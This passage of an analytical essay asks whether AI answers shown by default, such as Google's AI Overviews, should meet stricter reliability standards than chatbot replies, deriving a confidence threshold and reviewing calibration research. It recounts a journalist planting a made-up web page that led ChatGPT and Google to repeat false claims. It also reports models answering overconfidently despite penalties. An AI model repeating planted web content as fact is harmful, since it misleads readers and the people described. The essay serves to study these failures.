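# Should Required Reliability Depend on Where an AI Answer Is Displayed?

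## Where AI answers appear and what reliability means

An AI answer is text that a language model, a program trained to generate text, produces in reply to a question or search. Google places its AI Overviews above the ordinary links on its results page, where people see them without having asked for them. People open ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots specifically to get AI answers. Both kinds of answer are sometimes wrong, so companies, regulators and courts face the question of whether answers that appear by default should have to be more accurate than those people seek out.

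Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, received a tip that anyone could change what ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or the AI Overview told other people just by putting up a web page. To test this, he published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which cited the results of a made-up contest in South Dakota. He confirmed in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he had "hacked" ChatGPT this way.

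Suppose one reader types a search, expecting links, and finds a false ranking at the top of the page. Another asks a chatbot and gets the same ranking, word for word. If both products make this sort of error equally often, say one time in twenty, is that rate acceptable in both places?

### The placements in late 2026

A person can get an AI Overview just by running an ordinary Google search. Overviews appear on some searches, far more often for questions than for strings of keywords. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI Overviews*, puts the audience at over 2 billion people a month. An overview typically links to about eight sources, and the usual ranked links appear below it. Advertisements are often on the page too, and Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found some of them above the overview.

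AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, has its own tab next to Images, Videos and Shopping. It returns prose instead of a ranked list and takes follow-up questions in the same session (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Mode*). It accounted for only 6.8% of searches in October data from Similarweb, a firm that measures web traffic (Goodwin, 2026, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*).

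People use chatbots with web search, such as ChatGPT, Claude and the Gemini app, by opening a separate app or site and typing a message. The reply appears below the earlier conversation, with links to sources in or under the text but no separate list of search results.

The last two places are notifications and voice assistants. Some phones use AI to summarize several alerts in one line on the lock screen. That line is an "answer" only in a loose sense, because the user hasn't asked anything, but it is the clearest example of AI text that people see without requesting it. A voice assistant responds to a spoken question with a single spoken reply, often with no links and no screen.

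### Prominence and choice

Prominence and choice are two properties of these placements that are easy to confuse. Prominence is how strongly a placement draws attention compared with what surrounds it. Choice is whether the person picked a tool or mode that gives AI answers (opt-in use) or saw the answer without doing so (default exposure). Xu and colleagues base their contrast on choice, writing that chatbots are interfaces that "users actively choose", whereas Google injects overviews into the default search experience.

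| Placement | How a person reaches it | What else is there | Prominence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overview, shortened | Ordinary search | Ranked links, often ads | High | None |
| AI Overview, fully expanded | Ordinary search, mainly on desktop | Often nothing until the person scrolls | Very high | None |
| AI Mode | Its own tab, a home page button, or a box under an overview | Links to sources | Very high | Mostly opt-in |
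| Chatbot with web search | Opening an app or site | Earlier conversation, links to sources | Very high | Opt-in |
| Notification summary | It arrives on the lock screen | Other alerts | High but brief | Little, beyond a phone setting |
| Voice assistant | Speaking or pressing a button | Often nothing | Total | The person chose the assistant, though perhaps not an AI-written reply |

A chatbot's reply is more prominent than an overview because it has the window to itself. The chatbot row may look odd because people tend to speak of the overview as the prominent one, which it is compared with the tenth link on the page. Prominence alone therefore cannot justify a stricter standard for overviews than for chatbots. The justification would need some other difference, and choice is the obvious candidate.

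Whether people choose to see AI answers depends on where the answers appear rather than on the product. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* describes how Google first tested AI Overviews in Search Labs, where people sign up to try unfinished features, and later rolled them out to everyone by default.

### How the line blurred during 2026

Until the summer of 2026, Google initially loaded only the first few lines of a long overview and a "Show more" button. The box for follow-up questions appeared only after a click. The software that Xu and colleagues used to collect overviews in March and April had to press "Show more" every time to get the full text.

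In late August this changed for some searches. Schwartz (2026, *Google Testing Making AI Overviews Into AI Mode Responses*) reproduced a version in which the whole overview loads at once, with an "Ask anything" box already open and the ordinary links far down the page. Typing into the box starts an AI Mode conversation. Kerns (2026, *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*) found that many of these overviews filled the browser window on a desktop, while the same searches on a phone still gave the short version. Schwartz called it a test on 28 August, but three days later Schoon (2026, *Google is making AI Overviews even bigger on some search queries*) described the change as widely applied.

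Definitions followed in November, when searches for the meaning of a word began opening a fully expanded overview that fills the visible page, as Schwartz reported in *Google Search Expanding AI Overview Definitions By Default* (2026). The change may be less new than it sounds, since Kerns had got the same result on a desktop in August for everything he asked Google to define. Robby Stein of Google had told Schwartz that overviews expand only where the company's systems determine that it is "most useful", and that the expansion stops if a person has already begun to scroll.

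In the last week of November, the AI Mode button on Google's home page became a switch. Each press flips the page between ordinary Search and AI Mode, as Schwartz showed in *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like* (2026). Yahoo had announced a similar design earlier that month.

The content of the two Google products has also become more similar. *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews* (Southern, 2026) reports that the custom layouts and interactive tools that Google launched in AI Mode in 2025 started to reach AI Overviews in August. Other changes give more attention to the web pages behind the AI text. In October, *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced clearer links and more context about sources for both products.

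Expansion makes AI answers more prominent without changing how much choice users have. The switch on the home page makes choosing so easy that a stray click would count. The "Ask anything" box is harder to classify. A person who types into it has chosen to go on, but Google put the box there by default, and Goodwin credits AI Overviews with driving the growth of AI Mode. A fair share of AI Mode's "chosen" sessions probably began with an answer the user hadn't chosen to see. These sessions would be hard to classify under a rule based on product names, but a rule based on prominence and choice could at least describe them as default exposure until the first follow-up question and something closer to opt-in use afterwards.

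### How a search summary gets written

Google described the process in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, published in November 2026, which Schwartz summarised in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (2026). Germain's hot dogs are an example.

1. A person searches for the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists. Google's search engine ranks pages as it always has, the software checks that the results are relevant, and it passes snippets from them to a Gemini model, Google's own language model. Few pages cover this subject, so Germain's has little competition.
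2. The model may run related searches of its own, perhaps for the South Dakota contest. Google calls this "query fan-out". AI Mode leans on it heavily, splitting one request into many searches.
3. The model writes a single answer from what came back, then links to the pages that support it.
4. The software picks which links to show and how to lay them out, and Google applies further checks before the answer appears.

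Tying an answer to retrieved pages is generally called grounding. *Explaining grounding* (Rijo, 2026) defines it as connecting a model's output to source material, so that the answer is based on documents the system can point to as well as on what the model learned in training. Chatbots with web search do much the same thing. A chatbot that answers without searching relies only on its training.

Xu and colleagues compared the sites that overviews cite with the sites on the first page of results for the same search, and found that 29.8% of the cited sites were missing from that page. They concluded that Google selects sources for overviews by a separate mechanism from its ranking. Fan-out could also explain the difference, because an overview might cite a page that ranks well for a related search without ranking for the words the person typed. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart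 from outside Google.

Grounding an answer in a retrieved page doesn't make the page true. If the page is false, as Germain's was, a model can follow every step faithfully and still give a false answer with a link to its source.

### The parts of reliability

Reliability here means how often answers to a stated set of questions are correct and supported by their sources. An answer can meet one of these standards without meeting the other, so the word "accurate" alone is too imprecise.

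An answer is correct if it agrees with the facts and supported if it agrees with the pages it cites. The hot dog ranking is fully supported but false. An answer can also be correct without being supported. Xu and colleagues describe an overview that said tickets for the 2026 Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticket seller that none of the cited pages mentioned. The statement might be true, but readers could not check it by following the links.

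Their study shows how finely one can grade support. They broke each overview into single factual claims and had a language model compare each claim with the cited pages, using five labels:

- *Clear*: a cited page states the claim outright.
- *Vague*: the pages support it only in broader or less specific terms. An overview gave an end time for the 2026 Oscars ceremony, and the nearest evidence was an end time for the 2025 one.
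- *Ambiguous*: the cited pages disagree with each other, as when two of them dated the same film to different years.
- *Incorrect*: a cited page contradicts the claim. One overview had the Artemis II mission orbiting the Moon, when its sources described a flyby.
- *Omitted*: no cited page addresses the claim, as with the Coachella tickets.

Xu and colleagues count the first two labels as consistent with the sources and the other three as inconsistent. The Oscars example suggests that this standard is lenient, and a stricter auditor would find more inconsistency in the same overviews.

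Readers may misunderstand the label "omitted", which means that the sources leave out something the answer contains. Omission usually means the opposite, that the answer leaves out something the reader needed. For example, an answer might give the right adult dose of a painkiller, with a good source, but leave out the warning for people with liver disease. An audit that checks only the claims in the answer cannot catch this.

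The last part is stated confidence, or how sure the answer sounds compared with how likely it is to be right. An early version of Google's AI search carried the notice "Generative AI is experimental". Microsoft's *Google Search*, an entry in a collection of design examples, presents the notice as a way to reduce overreliance, which is when people act on wrong AI answers. It also warns that such measures can backfire. The notice is the same on every answer, so it doesn't help readers tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

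Any reliability figure also depends on whether one counts individual claims or whole answers. The overviews that Xu and colleagues checked contained about 13 claims each. If each claim had a 95% chance of being correct, and errors were independent, a 13-claim overview would be entirely correct 51% of the time (0.95 to the power of 13). A reader shown only the first four claims would see no errors 81% of the time. Displaying overviews in full can therefore show people more errors even if the model has not got worse.

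A measured rate depends just as much on the set of questions. Xu and colleagues used 55,393 trending Google searches, of which about half were about sport and only 278 about health. A rate from that set describes searches that were popular in the spring of 2026, which differ from what people ask when they are ill.

### Three senses of "required"

People who say an AI answer should have to reach some level of reliability may mean that a company, a regulator or a court should require it.

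A company's release standard is the threshold it sets for showing an answer. Google says it shows overviews where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". As Xu and colleagues point out, Google does not publish its threshold, so outsiders cannot check whether an answer met it, and Google can change it at any time.

A regulator's rule binds the company even if no one has been harmed yet. It might set a maximum error rate or require the company to assess and report risks. The European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority have both scrutinized AI Overviews, though Xu and colleagues link that scrutiny more to publishers' lost traffic and income than to wrong answers.

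A court applies its standard of liability after the fact, to one answer at a time. Someone complains that a particular statement was false and did damage, and the court decides whether the company must pay for it. The product's average accuracy has little effect on that decision. A company whose product is right 999 times in a thousand can lose a case over the remaining answer, while the maker of a much less accurate product may never be taken to court if its mistakes are all about trivial subjects.

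The thesis is that an AI answer people see by default should have to meet a higher standard of reliability, in any of these senses, than one they see after choosing a tool that gives AI answers. One rival view is that the standard should be the same wherever the answer appears. Another is that it should depend on the stakes of the question, so an answer about a drug dose should meet a higher standard than one about a film's release date, wherever they appear. A third is that the standard should be higher for chatbots because people may rely on them more.

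## Calculating how sure a system should be before it shows an answer

A company that can estimate how likely an answer is to be right has to choose a confidence threshold, the minimum estimated chance of being right at which it will show the answer. The company withholds answers below the threshold, and the reader gets whatever else is available. One way to hold AI Overviews to a higher standard than chatbots is to give them a higher threshold. A short calculation shows which facts would justify that.

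### Deriving the threshold

The calculation compares showing an answer with withholding it, for the average reader. It uses six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the answer is right.
- *b* is the benefit to a reader of acting on a right answer.
- *h* is the harm to a reader of acting on a wrong one.
- *a* is the share of readers who act on the answer if it is right.
- *w* is the share who act on it if it is wrong. Readers who catch errors bring *w* below *a*.
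- *v* is the value of the fallback, meaning what readers get if the company withholds the answer, such as a page of ordinary links.

The derivation goes as follows:

1. If the answer is right, a share *a* of readers act on it and each gains *b*, so the average reader gains *ab*.
2. If it is wrong, the average reader loses *wh*.
3. Nobody knows in advance which it is, so showing the answer is worth *p*·*ab* − (1 − *p*)·*wh* on average.
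4. Withholding it is worth *v*, so showing it is better if *p*·*ab* − (1 − *p*)·*wh* > *v*.
5. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*·(*ab* + *wh*) > *v* + *wh*, and dividing by the bracket gives the threshold:

**p > (v + wh) / (ab + wh)**

If everyone acts on every answer and there is no fallback, the threshold is *h*/(*b* + *h*). If the fallback is worth as much as a right answer (*v* = *ab*), the threshold rises to 1 and the company should never show an answer. Someone who types the name of their bank to reach its login page is close to this case, because they only want the link.

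The formula counts no benefit for readers who see the answer and don't act on it, though on a results page they could still use the links. Counting a benefit of *v* for those readers too changes the threshold to *w*(*h* + *v*) / (*a*(*b* − *v*) + *w*(*h* + *v*)). This changes the figures below by less than one percentage point, so the simpler formula is good enough.

### An invented example

Every number in this example is invented. Acting on a right answer gains 1 unit (*b* = 1), acting on a wrong one loses 9 units (*h* = 9), and everyone acts on right answers (*a* = 1).

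| Case | Wrong answers acted on (*w*) | Fallback (*v*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, half of wrong answers caught | 0.5 | 0 | 0.818 |
| Results page, a tenth caught, useful links | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.945 |
| Chat, a tenth caught | 0.9 | 0 | 0.890 |
| Results page, half caught, weaker links | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.873 |

The top two rows illustrate the thesis. People glance at the top of a results page and move on, while chatbot users read more critically. The results page also has decent links to fall back on. The company should therefore tolerate an 18% chance of error in the chat but only 5.5% on the page.

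The bottom two rows swap the checking rates and make the links worth slightly less. With these changes, the chatbot needs the higher threshold. Perhaps people on a results page check the answer against the links below it, while people using a chatbot see nothing next to the reply that would make them doubt it.

Swapping the checking rates doesn't by itself reverse the order. If the links were still worth 0.5, the results page's threshold would be 0.909, above the chat's 0.890. The order reverses only if the links are worth less than about 0.40. Someone who values the links above that level could therefore believe that chatbot users check less and still, without contradiction, want a stricter threshold for the results page.

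The fallback of zero in the chat rows is doubtful too, because a person whose chatbot declines to answer can open a search engine. If that option were worth 0.5 to them, the threshold in the top row would rise from 0.818 to 0.909, and most of the gap between chat and page would disappear. Links are also sometimes worth very little. In the search about hot-dog-eating journalists, the ordinary results would probably have included Germain's false page, so withholding the AI answer would not have left readers much better off.

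### Why audience size cancels out

Suppose *N* people see the answer instead of one. Showing it and withholding it are each worth *N* times as much on average, so *N* multiplies both sides of the inequality in step 4 and cancels out.

If showing an answer is worth the risk for each reader separately, it is worth the risk for all of them together. An error shown to two billion people is worse than the same error shown to two thousand, but withholding the answer from the larger audience also deprives more people of an answer that was probably right.

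Prominence and default exposure have no term of their own in the formula either. Placement can change the threshold in only three ways:

- It can change *w* relative to *a*, if people catch more errors in one place than in another. Experiments have measured some of this.
- It can change *h* relative to *b*, if people bring riskier questions to one place.
- It can change *v*, if one place offers better alternatives.

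This calculation counts only outcomes for readers, so any argument that people deserve more protection from answers they never asked for must rest on something else.

A growing product may still need a higher threshold if its new readers rarely check answers or have more to lose, because *w* and *h* then rise. That increase comes from who the readers are, so a small product aimed at the same people would need the same threshold.

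### Where audience size does count

Audience size matters a great deal for how much a company should spend on accuracy. Suppose that some improvement cuts the error rate by *d*, so that a share *d* of answers that would have been wrong are now right. Each of those answers gains the average reader *ab* and spares them *wh*. Over *N* views, the improvement is worth:

**N · d · (ab + wh)**

For the results page in the second row of the table, *ab* + *wh* is 9.1. Cutting its error rate from 5% to 4% would be worth 91,000 units over a million views and 91 million units over a billion. If the work costs the equivalent of a million units, only the company with a billion views should do it.

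This holds for costs that a company pays once, such as training a better model or hiring people to audit its answers. It does not hold for costs that recur with every answer. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) tests a method that breaks a question into parts and checks each one before answering, which takes extra computation every time. The paper concludes that the extra cost is justified only if a wrong answer is expensive enough. With a cost of *c* per view, the check pays off if *d*·(*ab* + *wh*) > *c*, and *N* has cancelled out again. (A company that stores an answer and shows it to everyone who types the same search would pay for the check once, which brings *N* back.)

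There is a sound argument that products with huge audiences should be more accurate, but it rests on audience size, not on whether answers appear by default. It applies to a chatbot with a billion users but not to an AI summary on a search engine that hardly anyone visits.

Average accuracy is different from the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that if every answer shown has a chance of being right above the threshold, the average must be above it too, possibly far above. With a threshold of 0.8, a product that mostly gets easy questions might be right 99% of the time, while one that gets harder questions might be right 88% of the time. An audit that finds different error rates in two products therefore doesn't prove that their makers set different thresholds.

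### Identical errors shown to many people

As long as harms simply add up from reader to reader, the threshold for showing everyone the same answer is the same as for giving each reader a separate one. This applies even to the case that people who worry about AI answers at the top of a results page often have in mind, where everyone gets the same wrong answer at once. Compare two products with a million readers each and a 5% chance of error. In the first, each reader gets a separate answer and the errors are independent, so about 50,000 people get a wrong answer, give or take a few hundred. In the second, all the readers get the same answer, so there is a 95% chance that nobody is misled and a 5% chance that a million people are. The expected number of people misled is 50,000 in both cases.

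Total harm doesn't always grow in proportion to the number of readers. If one person reads that a bank has failed and withdraws their savings, little happens, but if a million people do it on the same morning, the bank may really fail. People also correct each other less when everyone around them has read the same mistake. In cases like these, *h* grows with the number of people who see the error, so the threshold depends on audience size after all. Doubling *h* to 18 for the results page in the second row would raise its threshold from 0.945 to 0.971.

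Identical errors are easier to find and fix than different ones. If a million people see the same mistake, someone will probably notice and report it, and one correction then fixes it for everyone, while a million different mistakes in private chats may never be found. Whether this advantage outweighs the harm of showing everyone the same error probably depends on how fast the harm happens. A correction two days later is fine for a film's release date but useless for a bank run.

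Chatbots can produce identical errors as well. Germain's article would feed the same false ranking to any product that retrieved it.

### Chow's rule

The threshold is a version of C. K. Chow's 1970 rule for when a pattern recognition system, which sorts inputs into classes, should reject an input instead of classifying it. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) expresses the rule using three costs: rejecting (*R*), classifying correctly (*C*) and misclassifying (*E*). The system should give its answer if the chance of being right exceeds (*E* − *R*) / (*E* − *C*). A benefit is a negative cost, so for an AI answer *E* is *wh*, *C* is −*ab* and *R* is −*v*. Substituting these gives the formula above.

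Withholding an answer does little harm if the fallback is good, so a low cost of rejection means a high threshold. In the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), this cost varies from case to case. It ought to vary in search too, because some questions have an excellent official page and others have only forum posts. Using a single value of *v* for "the results page" simplifies worked examples, but a company could do better by estimating how good the links are for each search.

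Chow's rule also doesn't require a precise estimate of the chance that an answer is right, as long as the system can tell whether that chance is above the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a rejection cost of 0.2 and hence a threshold of 0.8. The system doesn't need to distinguish a chance above 0.88 from one above 0.96, because it answers in both cases.

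The harder requirement is that the probabilities be correct. Chow assumed they were fully known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that in real problems they usually aren't. Fumera and colleagues showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate. They proposed separate thresholds for different classes of data.

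### Confidence targets

An extra problem with language models is that the usual tests reward guessing. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so the best confidence threshold for such a test is zero. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy score was slightly lower.

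*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of this work, suggested adding an explicit confidence target to each test question. The model is told to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, while a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 and 0.9 means 9. The 0.9 target matches the invented example, where harm is nine times benefit. An exam has no readers who might catch a mistake and no links to fall back on, so *a* and *w* are both 1, *v* is 0, and the formula gives 0.9.

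The 2026 paper adds that a test can give partial credit for abstaining instead of taking points off for errors, and that a penalty of *L* has the same effect on strategy as a credit of *L*/(1 + *L*). With 75% credit for abstaining, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right, even though wrong answers lose no points. Partial credit for abstaining plays the same role as *v*, so a very good fallback can justify as strict a threshold as a serious harm can, though the debate is mostly about harm.

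### Getting a confidence figure that works

How well a threshold works depends on the estimate of *p* that the company compares with it. The estimate has to be calibrated, meaning that of the answers given a 90% chance of being right, about 90% are right.

Asking a model how confident it is is not enough. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, had ten models answer questions or abstain, with stated penalties of up to 100 points for errors. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is 99% sure. The models answered nearly everything regardless of the penalty. On a very difficult exam, Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89% and typically differed from its actual accuracy by about 50 percentage points.

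Wang and colleagues then used ordinary code, instead of the models, to decide which answers to keep. The code discarded any answer whose stated confidence fell below the correct threshold. Average scores under high penalties improved for all ten models on that exam, but they all stayed below zero, the score for never answering, because the models were overconfident.

Models seem to have thresholds of their own. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, abstains more often than it answers when its confidence is below 38.6%. With no checking and no fallback, that threshold would be right if a wrong answer did about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer did good, but it would be much too low for most health questions.

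The evidence is mixed on whether stating a threshold changes a model's behavior. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested in the 2026 paper (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four would have scored higher by never answering. Having the model write two separate answers, compare them, and abstain if they disagreed helped at every penalty.

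Smaller models did worse in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), which tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. A company that saw its product decline more questions after such an instruction might wrongly conclude that the product was applying the threshold.

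Moon also tried an external threshold. The model judged whether its own answer was correct, Moon corrected the resulting probabilities using questions with known answers, and code applied the threshold. At thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the models answered 46%, 17% and 4% of questions, and 71%, 82% and 89% of those answers were right. Those accuracies are roughly what the thresholds should produce, but the correction did not always work on other questions. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set about more obscure facts, the system at 0.75 scored worse than one that never answered. People ask search engines and chatbots different things, so a company that calibrates a system's confidence on chatbot questions can't assume that the calibration holds for searches.

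He and colleagues had more success by training a model to follow the target directly. In this training, the model tries each question several times and an algorithm reinforces the attempts that score above average. An earlier team had used the right penalties but failed, which He and colleagues traced to a step where the algorithm divides the scores by their spread. If a group of attempts contains only right and wrong answers, this division gives a penalty of 9 the same effect as a penalty of 1, so the model can learn almost nothing about the target. They removed the division, started with the full penalties and gradually scaled them down to keep training stable.

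Raising the target accuracy for a 4-billion-parameter model from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions it declined to answer from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still nine points short of the target. On a test of obscure facts, where the model got only 5% right when it had to answer, its accuracy fell short of the target by 38 points on average. A model seven times larger did little better on this test.

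A change in instructions can also greatly alter how often a model answers at a trained threshold. Moon trained a model to abstain, and at a threshold of 0.75 it answered only 1% of questions. Adding a request to keep the reply to a few words raised that to more than 93%. Overviews and notifications need short text, so a company would have to test the threshold with the exact instructions used for each placement.

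An estimate of *p* for an AI Overview has to include the chance that the retrieved page is false, which these tests barely address. It also has to cover the whole overview if readers might act on any part of it. For an overview with 13 independent claims to have a 94.5% chance of being entirely right, each claim would need a 99.6% chance of being right.

### Estimating harm

All of these 2026 experiments take the penalty as given and don't estimate how much harm a wrong answer does. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but they call this impractical because it depends on the problem, the application and the users. In their 2026 paper, they contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a wrong capacity limit for an elevator, and say it is difficult to judge how severe different harms are.

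A company that runs a search engine is in a better position than someone who writes a test. It knows the application, and it can see from the search whether the subject is a drug or a film. Rough categories would already help, because harm varies so much. Keeping the other invented values from the top two rows of the table and changing only *h* gives these thresholds:

| Harm of acting on a wrong answer (*h*) | Chat | Results page |
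|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.737 |
| 9 | 0.818 | 0.945 |
| 90 | 0.978 | 0.994 |

In the chat column, the chance of error that the company should tolerate falls from 67% for the least harmful kind of question to 2.2% for the most harmful, a factor of about 30. Moving an answer from chat to the results page reduces it by a factor of 2.5 to 3.6. The 90-to-1 range of harms is invented, but the real gap in harm between a wrong film release date and a wrong drug dose is probably wider. On these numbers, a chatbot's answer to the most harmful kind of question needs a stricter threshold (0.978) than an overview's answer to the middle kind (0.945). This favors the rival view that the standard should depend mainly on the stakes of the question.

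## Arguments from choice, responsibility and equal treatment

The threshold calculation does not depend on whether readers asked for an answer, so anyone who still wants a stricter standard for answers that appear by default needs an argument about what companies owe people. Critics of AI Overviews have made several such arguments, most of which depend on a factual claim that can be checked.

### The reader did not choose the answer

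Van Kolfschooten and Gross (2025), in *Invisible prescribers*, a commentary for doctors, include "lack of choice" among the dangers of AI health summaries. Most people who look up health information on Google, they write, "never chose to consult an AI system". They want regulators to hold AI search results to standards of accuracy, transparency and accountability. They don't compare overviews with chatbots, but their point is easy to turn into an argument for the thesis:

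1. People who open a chatbot accept the risk that an AI answer is wrong. People who run an ordinary search do not.
2. A company needs a better justification for exposing people to a risk they haven't accepted.
3. So a company should make sure that AI answers are wrong less often when they appear by default than when people open a chatbot to get them.

Google, not the searcher, decides how often AI overviews appear. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same set of about 12,000 searches in 2024 and 2025. In the United States, the share that returned an overview rose from 42% to 67%.

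The trouble is that the argument points to a different remedy. If the wrong lies in the lack of choice, Google could put it right with a permanent off switch and leave the error rate where it is. At present a person can only avoid overviews one search at a time, by adding "-AI" to the query or opening the "Web" tab. Common Sense Media (2026), in *Google Search: AI Overview & AI Mode*, recommends just such a switch for parents and schools, with AI features off by default for children. (The organisation is an American nonprofit that rates technology for families.)

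A defender of the argument can reply that hardly anyone would use the switch, because people tend to keep the default. That claim can be tested, and so can the claim that searchers don't know what they are reading. Xu and colleagues write that many people may not realize a machine wrote the overview, but they studied search results rather than the people who read them.

### What opening a chatbot consents to

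A surgeon asking for consent tells the patient what could go wrong, roughly how often it does, and what the alternatives are. Chatbot users aren't given comparable information. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) collects the notices that companies attach to their products. In 2023 OpenAI warned that ChatGPT might be wrong about "people, places or facts", and by May 2024 it warned that ChatGPT "can make mistakes". Google told Gemini users to check replies with a built-in feature, then warned that the feature also makes mistakes. None of these notices gives an error rate, which would be hard to state because it varies so much with the question. Microsoft, meanwhile, was promoting its Bing chatbot with the words "Get an actual answer".

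A person who opens a chatbot has accepted, at most, that an AI writes the replies and that AIs make mistakes. A searcher who reads the notice on an AI overview knows the same, but the notice is easy to miss. Google didn't dispute that its medical answers first appear without the notice, or that the notice sits below the overview in smaller, lighter type, according to the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*.

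Without informed consent, the argument rests only on some risks being easier to avoid than others. Someone who distrusts AI can avoid ChatGPT by doing nothing, but has to take an extra step in every Google search to avoid an AI overview. This difference is probably too small to justify a large gap in standards, though it could justify a modest one. It also disappears when a school or employer makes people use a chatbot, and a company could create it artificially by requiring one click to see the answer.

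### People whom the answer describes

Suppose someone asks an AI about a local builder and reads that he was convicted of fraud, but the conviction, though real, belongs to another builder with the same name. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this kind of mistake entity conflation, in which true facts produce a false answer about someone.

A reader can accept a risk only on their own behalf. The builder didn't search for or agree to anything, so the reader's choice of a chatbot can't reduce what the company owes him. This is where the consent argument fails most clearly. But if the builder's claim doesn't depend on what the reader chose, he is owed the same care in ChatGPT as at the top of Google. His case therefore doesn't by itself support the thesis, though critics of overviews sometimes treat it as if it does.

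A stricter standard for overviews requires the further premise that more people see them. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, argues roughly this in The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), where he says to worry about the scale, not the accuracy rate. Audience size did not affect the threshold earlier because extra readers bring extra benefits as well as extra harm. Here, however, the readers get the benefits and the builder suffers the harm. Saving a million people a few seconds each does not make up for the customers he loses, and he loses more as the audience grows. Bader's worry is therefore stronger for people described in an answer than for people reading it, but it applies just as much to a chatbot with a huge audience. Evidence could show where people look up names and how often each product mixes them up.

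Strict requirements can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. In *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, Manic (2026) expects that companies facing liability will make their systems more cautious, and that AI answers will then stop naming businesses that are easily confused with others. An honest builder with a common name might disappear from AI answers as a result.

### The company vouches for what it puts first

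Another argument concerns the company's conduct, whatever the reader knew or chose:

1. A company that puts its own summary above everyone else's pages invites people to rely on it.
2. The more strongly a company invites reliance, the more careful it has to be.
3. Chatbot makers invite less reliance than Google does with its overviews.
4. So overviews should meet a higher standard.

Google's own account of AI Overviews supports the first step. Google describes them as rooted in quality and safety systems that it has refined for more than 20 years. Richard Whitt, a former Google employee, told the Mozilla Foundation in 2024 that the company now gathers material from many sources and presents it as "The Truth". When an interviewer showed Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, an overview that disagreed with the results beneath it, he called the overview "probably more opinionated than it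 should be", Search Engine Journal reported.

The claim about chatbot makers is the weak step. A chatbot's reply is also the company's own product, in the company's own voice, with no other results around it, and "Get an actual answer" invites people to rely on it as plainly as anything Google has written. A high position also doesn't always signal approval, since advertisements sometimes appear above the overview. The argument would be better if it held each company to what it tells people. A company that advertises a "high bar for quality" would then have to meet a higher standard than one that labels its product an experiment, wherever the text appears.

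Errors in search may still be worse. Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, said that people sometimes ask a chatbot and then check the answer on Google, according to PPC Land's *Google search chief addresses AI transformation challenges*. She has an obvious interest in saying so, but if this is common, a wrong overview does extra damage because it is the last check people make. Researchers could test this by showing people the same false text as an overview and as a chatbot reply, and comparing how many believe it.

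### Less experienced users

Xu and colleagues found overviews on 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and on 9.5% of the rest. They suggest that less experienced searchers may therefore see more AI answers, since practised searchers type short strings of keywords. Less experienced searchers may also be worse at spotting mistakes. Aral and colleagues cite an experiment in which links to sources raised trust in AI search results, even when the links were wrong, and raised it more among people with less education. If a company should take the most care where its audience is least able to protect itself, this evidence favors a stricter standard for overviews.

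Children are the most obvious case. Common Sense Media reports that three quarters of American teens and tweens use AI answers in search results. Google gives everyone under 18 the same version of these answers.

The link between inexperience and exposure is still a guess. Xu and colleagues used software to enter their searches, so their data include no users. Many experienced searchers now write full questions too. Browsing records that included people's age and education could settle the matter if they also covered chatbots.

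Even if the guess is right, the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because people who can't judge a list of links get little from one and may lose the most when Google withholds a plain answer. In the earlier invented example, the threshold for the results page was 0.945. It falls to 0.92 for a reader who catches no errors but for whom the links are worth 0.2 instead of 0.5. Vulnerable readers strengthen the case for accurate answers in general, and for offering those readers something better than an unreliable summary or ten links.

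### One standard everywhere

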